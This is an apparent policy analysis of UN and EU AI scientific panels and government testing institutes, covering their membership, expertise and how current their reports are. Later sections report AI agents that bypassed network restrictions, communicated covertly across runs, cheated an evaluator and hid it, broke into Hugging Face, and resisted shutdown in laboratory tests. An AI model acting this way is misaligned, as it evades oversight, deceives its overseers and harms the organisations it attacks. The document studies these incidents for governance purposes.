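EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year in between. It did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, however, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could send an alert. An authority can neglect even the advisers attached to it, as the Commission did here.

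Since then, the panel has had some influence without using the alert. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on recent incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

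The response to the Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for attaching advisers to an authority. The UN Panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, before the EU panel's special meeting, and related it to wider research on misaligned agents and the control of AI. But the UN Panel has no power to require OpenAI to disclose other incidents. The AI Office does, and within seven weeks of the special meeting the EU panel's members had helped to decide what the office should ask. Companies that give incorrect or misleading answers risk a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

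The case is weaker for the alert itself. The Commission does not need one to begin an investigation, and it sent its first formal requests to developers on 29 August without any publicly known warning from the panel. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, companies that build on someone else's model can complain to it about that model, and The Standard quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that it had received a report on another loss of control. An alert would add most if the Commission already had grounds for concern but hesitated to act, because a formal warning from 31 experts would be embarrassing to ignore, at least if the public heard about it.

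The Commission could well hesitate to act on an alert about a leading American model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office would receive the alert during this dispute and could lawfully close it.

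### Institutes that test models

Government AI institutes can test models directly, which an assessment panel cannot. The best-known are AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If a developer claims that its new model refuses to help with attacks on power grids, a panel can report the claim and check whether published studies support it. An institute with access can send the model thousands of requests, test a version with the safeguards switched off, and watch what the model does in a simulated network. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix any problems the institute finds.

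Institutes also advise their governments directly, so a minister can ask one to test a particular model and receive an answer that no company wrote. This reduces the dependence on developers' own data that limits the UN Panel, but does not remove it, because the developer usually decides what access to give.

In the United States, that access depends on developers' consent. CAISI made agreements on pre-release testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order of June 2026 also allows developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives CAISI's parent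 agency a consultative role. Early access is of limited use if CAISI, the government's main tester, does not receive it.

A company that gives access voluntarily may explain how its model works and help testers get its best performance, whereas one under legal compulsion may provide the minimum. But a company that volunteers access can also set conditions or withdraw access, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

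The EU relies on law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe. Before then the EU also depended on goodwill. When concern grew about Anthropic's Mythos model, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it.

Using a legal right to evaluate models requires people who can do the work. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety at the time. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight. The Commission can also appoint members of the EU panel to carry out evaluations, if this does not compromise their other panel work. The panel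 could therefore be more directly involved in testing than either of the global assessments, though there is no public record of a member having carried out an evaluation yet.

Few countries have either option. Even if the Commission's membership of the international network of AI institutes counts for all 27 EU states, more than 150 UN members were outside the network when it began. If all expert advice came from institutes and regulators, those countries would be relying on what other governments told them.

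Other governments might not trust an American institute's findings. Lovelace told the UN that the United States would do all it could to accelerate AI innovation, so a foreign minister could fairly wonder whether the institute would publicise a finding that damaged American exports. The June order also classifies the process of designating the most advanced models, so other countries cannot check it. American officials would presumably be just as wary of Chinese tests. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, and governments may end up choosing which test results to trust along political lines.

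Common testing methods would help, and the network of institutes is already working on them. Institutes could also let a counterpart abroad repeat their most important tests, though this needs the developer's consent or a law that allows it. Even then, a government with no institute would need someone to tell it which results agree. The UN Panel could do this, but only with findings that institutes are willing to publish or share. The EU does not seem to regard its own panel as a replacement for the UN Panel. At the Global Dialogue in July, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, argued that governments need a credible and independent scientific baseline.

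## Does balancing seats by region cost expertise?

Critics of regional balance argue that it excludes people who know more than some of the members chosen. Rahimi-Midani (2025) warned in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that the UN Panel's limit of two members per nationality or affiliation "may exclude world-class talent", especially people with dual nationality or ties to several institutions.

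Defenders of regional balance reply that leading specialists from a few countries miss the same problems. The Panel's preliminary report for the United Nations gives an example from Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Someone who evaluates models only in English might never think to look for such errors.

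Critics of regional balancing tend to think of experts as people who build and test frontier AI, most of whom work in a few places, while defenders tend to think of people who know what AI does in a particular clinic, language or labour market. A panel that has to cover opportunities, risks and impacts needs both.

### Forty seats under three rules

The table divides 40 seats among the regional groups in several ways. Equal quotas give each group eight, as the UN's zero draft did for its advisers. Proportional quotas follow the number of states in each group on the UN's current list. The third column of figures counts the actual members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by the nationalities on its *Panel Members* page, and the last counts them by where they work.

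| Regional group | Equal quotas | Proportional quotas | Actual, by nationality | Actual, by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Eastern European | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Western European and other | 8 | 6 | 15 | 21 |

Under its duty of balance, the UN Panel became much more Western than it would have been under either quota. The Western group has 15 seats, two and a half times its proportional share. That is one seat for every two states, compared with about one for every eight in the Eastern European group.

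Equal and proportional regional quotas would each move nine seats. Equal quotas would take seven from the Western group and two from the Asia-Pacific group, and give five to Eastern Europe and four to Latin America and the Caribbean. Proportional quotas would take all nine from the Western group and spread them across the other four groups. If regional balance reduces expertise, the UN has so far given up less expertise than it would have under either quota.

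Whether moving nine seats would lower the standard depends on how many strong candidates each region has. The UN received more than 2,600 applications but has published no regional breakdown, so the figures that follow are invented. Suppose one applicant in twenty was outstanding, or about 130 people for 40 seats. If Eastern Europe supplied applicants in proportion to the number of countries in the region, about 310 people applied from there and about 15 were outstanding, more than enough to fill eight seats. If it supplied only 3% of applicants, about four were outstanding, and an equal quota would have forced officials to fill the other four seats with people who were not.

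A quota therefore doesn't reduce expertise until a region runs out of outstanding candidates, after which every further seat reserved for that region does. The UN could show where that point lies, without naming anyone, by publishing how many applicants from each region passed its merit screening. That point would also depend on gender and discipline, which officials had to balance along with region. They might find plenty of outstanding Latin American candidates but only one who studies cybersecurity.

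### What the two-person cap does

The cap looks most severe for the United States and China, which build most frontier AI but can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. According to the preliminary report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

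If the UN had allocated seats in proportion to computing power, the United States would have 30, China 6 and the rest of the world 4. Allocating them in proportion to notable models would give the United States 22, China 13 and the rest of the world 5.

But neither measure counts experts. Computing power shows where the machines are, while the people who train models on them come from many countries. The cap applies to nationality, so an Indian citizen who works on frontier models in California counts towards India's two seats, only one of which India has used. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models in 2025, so many of the Americans excluded by the cap presumably work for developers, and the UN would have had to consider their conflicts of interest carefully anyway.

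The cap may also have had less effect than its critics expected. Ressa told reporters that the 40 members came from 37 countries, according to The National, so only three countries have the maximum of two. Officials could have filled the 40 seats from 20 countries, and the rules allowed a second member from France, India, Japan or the United Kingdom. Officials chose to spread the seats far more widely than the cap required, so critics who want more specialists from the leading research countries should object mainly to that choice.

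The UN General Assembly did not explain in its resolution how to count dual nationals, an ambiguity Rahimi-Midani warned about. Rita Orji, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University, is a citizen of both Nigeria and Canada, and the UN lists her under Nigeria. If she also counted as Canadian, she and Bengio would have filled Canada's allowance. A sentence in the next open call saying which nationality counts would fix this.

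### Nationality and place of work

Ten of the 40 members have biographies that mention only posts outside the country the UN lists them under:

| Member | Listed under | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Kenya |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | Austria |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | United States |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | Switzerland |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | United States |
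| Anna Korhonen | Finland | United Kingdom |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | United States |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Canada |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | United States |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | United States |

Four others work abroad and also hold a post in their home country or helped found an organisation there. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

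Counting the ten by workplace instead of nationality moves six of them into the Western group, giving it a majority of 21 of the 40 seats. This count is cautious because it leaves people with posts in two countries, or with no stated location, in the group of their nationality. The United States count rises from two members to seven, or eight with Ressa, who also teaches at Columbia University. Switzerland has no national on the Panel, but two members are professors at ETH Zurich.

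The Panel's membership weakens both sides' arguments. The cap has not cut the Panel off from American research, since Princeton alone has two members, the most the affiliation limit allows. But regional balance has brought in less local experience than the list of nationalities suggests, because four of the eight African members are professors at universities in Europe or North America.

Nationality is still informative. Orji grew up in a Nigerian town without electricity, and her research in Canada includes systems for under-served populations. Scientists who emigrated may keep the language, the contacts and an interest in problems that colleagues overlook. But they are less likely to know how a hospital in their home country bought its AI software last year, or why its nurses stopped using it. Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala are better placed to find out.

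A cap on place of work would be a poor replacement for the nationality rule. If the UN allowed only two members based in each country, five of the seven who work in the United States would have to leave. Those five could easily include the members listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The UN would do better to keep the nationality rule and have officials report the number of members by both nationality and place of work, so that governments could see when a region's seats had gone almost entirely to people who left it.

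### What the members know

The UN sorts members' backgrounds into three categories: core technical AI, applied AI and safety, and policy and ethics. It does not say which members belong in each. The table below sorts members by the main subject in their official biographies. The biographies are only two or three sentences long, so several placements are debatable.

| Main subject | Number | Members |
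|---|---|---|
| AI methods, including machine learning and language technology | 12 | Alhanai, Bengio, Coello Coello, Korhonen, Ludermir, Nickel, Palmer, Ravindran, Sankowski, Savarese, Schölkopf, Teo |
| Uses of AI in science, health or industry, and infrastructure | 11 | Barral, Demirköz, Dieng, Dramé, Kumar, Marivate, Mateen, Orús, Rokach, Tadesse, Wang |
| Ethics, rights, governance and social effects | 7 | Coeckelbergh, Heidari, Korolova, Livingstone, Lu, Neznamov, Ressa |
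| How people interact with computers and data | 4 | El-Assady, Kim, Orji, Ottley |
| Biography too general to classify | 6 | Bissyandé, Bravo, Matsuo, Nabende, Pirker, Song |

Far fewer members seem to work on frontier systems. Under a narrow rule, members count if their biographies describe current research on frontier, generative or agentic AI, or a post leading AI research at a company that trains frontier models. Joëlle Barral, Maximilian Nickel and Silvio Savarese qualify. Bengio's biography lists posts rather than research, but he is included as a fourth because LawZero, which he co-leads, works on safer designs for advanced AI. Including anyone who builds large language models, or works for a company that does, adds Leslie Teo, Tadesse and Andrei Neznamov, for a total of seven. By this estimate, between 10% and 18% of the Panel works on the systems that prompted governments to ask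 for advice.

None of the four members who meet the narrow rule holds an American or Chinese seat; they are listed under Canada, France, Germany and Italy. The American seats went to Vipin Kumar, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, who works on language. The UN could have given either seat to someone who studies frontier models, so the cap cannot explain why it didn't. Officials may have wanted a range of fields, or may have found that the best-known frontier researchers had not applied for unpaid work.

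All four come from the Western group, which would have had six seats under proportional quotas. Officials could have kept all four, but that would have left only two seats for the group's other specialists, who now hold 11. They include Sonia Livingstone, an authority on children's rights online, and Bernhard Schölkopf, who studies causal inference. Depending on what officials chose to protect, the Panel might well have lost more expertise on AI's social effects than on frontier models.

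The biographies also show gaps in expertise that have little to do with regions. Teo, a former chief economist at Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is the only member whose biography mentions economics, yet the Panel has a working group on the economy and jobs. The UN could find economists in every region. Lior Rokach's biography is the only one to mention cybersecurity. None mentions biological weapons or testing frontier models, though Bengio and colleagues list Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, among the writers of the 2026 Safety Report. When the current terms end in 2029, the UN could reduce these gaps by listing the specialisms it needs before considering candidates.

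### Does a mixed group judge better?

There is a mathematical reason to expect that it can. When several people estimate a number and someone averages their guesses, the following is always true:

*squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses*

The variance measures how far the guesses are spread around their own average. For a given level of individual error, a wider spread makes the group more accurate.

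Suppose 20% of workers in a country use AI every week, and three experts have to estimate the figure. If all three rely on the same surveys from rich countries and guess 35%, their average squared error is 225, the variance of their guesses is zero, and the group is wrong by 15 points. Now suppose three experts with different sources guess 38%, 2% and 26%. Individually they are slightly worse, with an average squared error of 228. But subtracting the variance of their guesses, 224, leaves a squared error of 4 for the group, so their average of 22% is wrong by only 2 points.

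The same arithmetic can favour the critics. Suppose the correct answer to a technical question is 20%, and three specialists guess 18%, 20% and 22%, so their average is exactly right. If the first and third are replaced by people who don't know the subject and guess 38% and 50%, the average rises to 36%. The newcomers add variety, but both guess too high, so the variety does not make up for their lack of knowledge.

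A mixed group helps when its members have different evidence and make different mistakes, so regional balance is useful to the extent that it brings in such people. But a professor from Dakar and one from Riga may have read much the same studies if they work in the same American department.

The Panel works by consensus rather than by averaging its members' guesses. If one member thinks a risk is large and another thinks it is small, averaging would give a middle estimate, while a search for consensus might leave the risk out. A panel that wants to benefit from its members' variety should ask them for separate written judgements before they discuss a question, and publish the range. This would be easy for numerical questions, such as the probability that AI agents will soon complete week-long programming tasks without help.

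The preliminary report shows what evidence from more countries can add. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A panel that looked only at the American figures could have mistaken a result from one labour market for a general one. The report also finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. It adds that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as East African scams that use mobile money.

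Regional balance should not get all the credit for this. The Danish and Tigrinya studies were already published, and a well-read panel from three countries could have cited them. The Safety Report's latest edition has less on such subjects, but its chair deliberately narrowed the scope, so comparing the two reports cannot isolate the effect of membership. There is little rigorous research on advisory committees, so the case for balance rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

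Regional balance also cannot supply research that nobody has done. According to the preliminary report, evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and economic studies focus more on large firms and formal jobs. A member from Kampala can point out that no study covers informal traders, and can stop colleagues from applying findings about American office workers to them. But there will be no findings about those traders until someone funds a study.

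### Adding specialists without giving up balance

The easiest remedy is to bring specialists into the working groups. The resolution allows the Panel to set up such groups and to "consult informally with external experts", and its nationality cap does not apply to those experts. If each of the seven groups recruited three specialists, the Panel would gain 21 people, including economists and model testers from any country.

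The Panel does not seem to have made much use of outside experts before July. It describes its report as a foundation for wider consultation with them. The people it credits for help with the text are all UN staff. Three from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on content, and nine rapporteurs came from bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO. On the published record, members had more help with writing than with subjects outside their expertise. They have some time to change this before the next annual report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

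The resolution's disclosure rules do not cover outside experts who are consulted informally. Someone the UN would have turned down for a seat could still advise a working group, and readers might never know. The Panel should ask for the same disclosures from anyone who comments on a draft, and publish their names.

A more ambitious remedy is to choose a report's supervisors and its authors by different criteria. The IPCC and IPBES already do this, and the Safety Report goes further by limiting governments' nominees to an advisory role. On the UN Panel, the 40 members could set the questions, choose authors purely for their expertise, and approve the chapters those authors write.

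Using outside authors would add technical depth while keeping the membership regionally balanced, but it could also repeat the flaw in the zero draft, which guaranteed the regions seats on the weaker committee. If most authors came from five American and British universities, members from elsewhere would spend their time correcting drafts whose basic approach they had not chosen. Pairing each outside author with a member from a different region would reduce that risk. Members would still have to do a fair amount of the writing, because the resolution requires them to commit to taking a substantial part in both drafting and reviewing.

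Paying for members' time would widen the pool of people who can afford to serve. The resolution encourages donors to support participants from developing countries with travel money, but travel was a small part of the work. In three months the Panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. A research director whose employer treats Panel work as part of the job can fit this in much more easily than a senior lecturer with a full teaching load. If the UN paid employers for one day a week of each member's time, the total would equal eight full-time posts. The money would probably have to come from voluntary contributions, since the resolution requires the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the first report. Even a smaller fund limited to members without a company salary would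 help. The UN would need to announce it in the open call, because people who cannot afford unpaid work will not apply in the hope of being paid later.

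## Can appointed panels keep pace with AI?

Appointing a panel takes time, and so does writing its assessment. The members' knowledge then becomes increasingly out of date until new people join. At the UN Panel's first meeting, Guterres told members they were "in a race against time" and had a few months to produce an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

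### From resolution to report

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution to open call | 26 August to 25 September 2025 | 30 |
| Applications | 25 September to 31 October 2025 | 36 |
| Screening and choice of the list | 31 October 2025 to 4 February 2026 | 96 |
| General Assembly considers the list and votes | 4 to 12 February 2026 | 8 |
| Appointment to first meeting | 12 February to 3 March 2026 | 19 |
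| First meeting to preliminary report | 3 March to 1 July 2026 | 120 |
| Total | | 309 |

Choosing the members took 170 days, and producing the preliminary report took another 139. UN officials spent more than half of the 170 days screening applications and settling the list, while the General Assembly needed only eight days for its part. Before that, governments had taken about eleven months to turn the promise in the Global Digital Compact into a resolution.

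Members are selected once per three-year term, so the 170-day selection process averages about 57 days per year of service. The gap between reports matters more because it recurs. The Panel plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard, and governments will receive it about ten months after the first.

Readers also need time to study a report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report five days before the Global Dialogue opened. The executive summary was available in all six official UN languages, but the full text was at first available only in English and French, so a delegate who works in Arabic or Spanish initially had only a few pages to read.

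The Safety Report started faster than the UN Panel. Its interim report took six months from commission to publication, including the time spent recruiting writers. The UN Panel's members wrote faster than that once they were appointed. The first full edition of the Safety Report came about eight months after the interim report, and the second came about a year after the first.

The IPCC took more than seven years to complete its sixth assessment. Governments elected the Bureau in October 2015, the first main volume came out in August 2021, and the synthesis report followed in March 2023. That pace is workable for climate science because the atmosphere's response to carbon dioxide doesn't change while scientists write, but AI researchers are studying products that companies replace every few months.

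A report can miss important findings even if it is published soon after it is finished. Writers need an evidence cut-off, a date after which they stop adding new findings, because reviewers cannot check a text that keeps changing. The first full Safety Report had a cut-off of 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, and Bengio thought them important enough to add a note before publication in January.

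### How fast is the field moving?

The most widely used measure of speed comes from the testing organisation METR. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, works out how long people take on them, and has the model attempt each one. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written like this:

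*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

In February 2026, the month the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. If *β* were 1, a value chosen here to keep the sums simple, such a model would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and only half of 12-hour tasks. To get a 99% success rate, a user would have to stick to tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less.

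The measure has other limits. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most office work. METR also revises its numbers. A correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Three months into the Panel's term, this measure, the best available, was already running out of sufficiently long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the current set.

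Estimates of the doubling time vary. The Panel's preliminary report for the United Nations gives a range of four to seven months. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, calculated 89 days for the period since 2024, and several later estimates are close to four months. The arithmetic is simple:

*new horizon = old horizon × 2^(months passed / doubling time in months)*

If the length of software project that models can complete half the time doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reports and 512-fold over a panel member's three-year term. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach about three years of one person's work by the end of that term.

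METR estimates AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. A panel appointed for those three years would have seen the time horizon double at least eight times.

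The figure of 512 still only illustrates the problem and is not a forecast. Over the same term, a doubling time of seven months would give a factor of about 35, and one of 89 days would give about 5,000, so the estimate is too uncertain to plan around. Nobody has a set of three-year tasks to check it against, and the trend could slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity. A report also does not go out of date as fast as the horizon grows, because some parts, such as a chapter on children's rights, do not depend mainly on how well models can program.

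### How current was the preliminary report?

The report covers seven domains, one for each of the Panel's working groups, in about 60 pages including references. According to its introductory note, it uses the best evidence available at the time of publication, but the note gives no cut-off date, which can only be estimated from the references. The Panel used revenue figures for AI companies that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, had dated 28 May 2026, 34 days before the report came out. It also used a May article in which Mozilla engineers described using Mythos to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

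The report's references are impressively recent for a document by 40 unpaid people, but some of its most important figures are older than the references suggest. Its chart of METR's time horizons, which the Panel adapted from an Epoch AI page with data ending in December 2025, has a scale labelled up to four hours. The Panel also cites METR's page of 8 May, the day METR added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The chart was therefore about two doublings behind a source in the report's own bibliography.

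The lag left the executive summary partly out of date. It predicts that if the trend continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By METR's measure, which uses a 50% success rate, agents could already complete tasks of sixteen hours, or two working days, almost eight weeks before governments read that prediction.

Similarly, the report's longest case study of dangerous capabilities describes Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published the safety documentation for that model's successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June (*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*), presumably too late for the Panel to rewrite the passage.

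There are also signs of haste. In the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while in the economics chapter the figure is roughly 60% of American employment, compared with 1940. A claim that "AI developers" use AI to write 75% of their new code is based on a blog post by Google's chief executive about Google. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where they probably meant "unanimous". None of these errors changes a finding. Another month of checking would have caught them, but the Global Dialogue would have been over by then.

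### What the summer overtook

The Panel's benchmark scores were the first to go out of date. It reported that the best result on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, had meanwhile issued a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the Panel's scores may come from the uncorrected set. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and Epoch AI had declared that tier too easy to be informative, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

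Events also overtook the passages on AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, and this mattered more for governments. In July the Panel wrote that AI systems had violated their safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down, and that new risks "may arise" when several agents interact. News then emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

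The break-in was part of a longer series of events. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator, then tried to hide it. They compromised systems at both companies, and no human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* adds that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

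This made the July wording look cautious within weeks. In September, Bengio drew the contrast himself in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, saying that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

But faster writing would not have helped. The agents' activity began in May, while members were still drafting, and Hugging Face made the attack public only on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Panel published its report on AI agents without knowing about either set of events, which would have been among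 its best evidence. It could not have shortened the time companies take to discover and disclose incidents by changing its own timetable.

### What broad consensus leaves out

Bengio told the General Assembly that the Panel includes points supported by a sufficient majority of its members. The published disclaimer calls this a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

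A rule like this affects speed as well as content. A result from last month has usually not been replicated and has received little criticism, and most of the 40 members work in other specialities. The few who understand it have to persuade the rest or leave it out. Evidence that everyone has had time to study is easier to include, but in AI it tends to describe older models.

Panels that work by consensus also tend to avoid committing to dates. The report's section on possible trajectories sorts developments into short, medium and long term without saying how many years each covers. "Early agentic systems" handling real tasks are short term, "orchestrated networks of AI agents" are medium term, and self-improving agents are long term. That is little help to a minister deciding when to fund a testing institute. Some members must have had dates in mind, and a table of their individual estimates,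 showing the spread, would have been more useful than an undated list.

Tucker and colleagues go further and accuse the Panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" although its mandate is to document disagreement. They are right that a reader cannot tell where the members disagree, but somewhat unfair to the text, which does show where published studies conflict. In economics, for example, it presents both an estimate that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years and a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It also lists subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI makes a deliberately caused pandemic more likely.

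The Panel does not cover military AI because the resolution limits it to the non-military domain. Its members read this limit as also excluding the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

### What the Panel has published since

In July the Panel planned short thematic briefs on pressing issues as they arose. Its examples were the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible briefs on space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The first brief, published on 21 September, 82 days after the preliminary report, instead analysed the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

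That was 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and only 26 days after METR published an independent investigation. The brief relies on that investigation and on the two companies' own accounts. This is quick for a UN body with no standing procedure for emergencies. But the timing was also convenient because world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly, so it is hard to say how quickly the Panel would move at another time of year.

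The brief adds analysis that the news coverage mostly lacked. As quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, it distinguishes a system that answers wrongly out of ignorance from a capable one whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Developers can often fix ignorance by making the system more competent, but more competence can make the behaviour worse if the goal is wrong. The brief also traces the incident to simultaneous failures in several layers of protection: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

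The Panel's brief was out of date in one respect almost immediately. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on 20 September, the day before the brief appeared, another OpenAI agent bypassed network filtering during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Panel had prepared for such developments by publishing the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it would update at the same web address, with earlier versions listed below so that readers could see what changed. The annual report would benefit from being updated in the same way.

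The Panel's other quick option is a speech, which a co-chair can prepare in days without 40 signatures. There is no public record of another briefing to the General Assembly since June. However, IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Bengio spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI in September, where he was the only speaker from outside industry apart from member states' representatives. But listeners may not know which parts of such a speech are the Panel's findings and which are Bengio's own opinions.

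### Findings that age slowly

Defenders of yearly reports can reply that most of what governments need to know changes much more slowly than benchmark scores. The preliminary report gives many examples, including a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. On a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The next model will probably solve the exercises better, but copying its answers will still be a poor way to learn.

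In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it flagged. Electricity took decades to clearly raise productivity in factories because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. A health or industry minister could still act on either point several years from now.

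Claims about frontier AI can last too, if they describe a rate or a mechanism. The Panel reported that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale, had risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. The record score had changed several times in between, but the rate had hardly changed. Warnings about mechanisms have held up even better. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a session in February that the main new risk since the previous Safety Report was agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with each other. This fairly describes what happened at OpenAI between May and July.

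Governments are also slow. A six-month-old report may still be well ahead of what most ministries know, and a law that takes three years to pass should not depend on last month's benchmark scores. When the panel's report came out, Bengio said that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and "governments' ability to adapt", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

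This reply works for perhaps five of the seven domains. It is much weaker for the science of AI and for security, where officials sometimes have to decide within weeks whether a new model threatens hospitals or power grids. Those two subjects are the main reason governments wanted advice on frontier AI.

### Shorter updates

The average age of the evidence that a reader finds in the latest report is easy to estimate:

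*average age = time from cut-off to publication + half the interval between reports*

If a panel reports yearly and publishes a month after its evidence cut-off, the evidence in its latest report is seven months old on average. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 3.4-fold over those seven months. Quarterly updates would reduce the average age to two and a half months and the growth to about 1.5-fold.

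Quarterly updates on all seven domains would exhaust the members, many of whom already have two or three Panel meetings a week. Updating only the science and security chapters would mean six short papers a year on top of the annual report. The Safety Report's team managed two Key Updates in 2025 with paid staff. The Panel would therefore need more help or a lower target, such as one update on each subject halfway between annual reports. Members could keep these updates short by recording only which earlier statements no longer hold.

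The easiest improvement would be for the Panel to print a cut-off date for each chapter and chart, which needs no extra meetings. With those dates, a reader in Geneva would have known that the time-horizon chart described the end of 2025.

### Renewing the members

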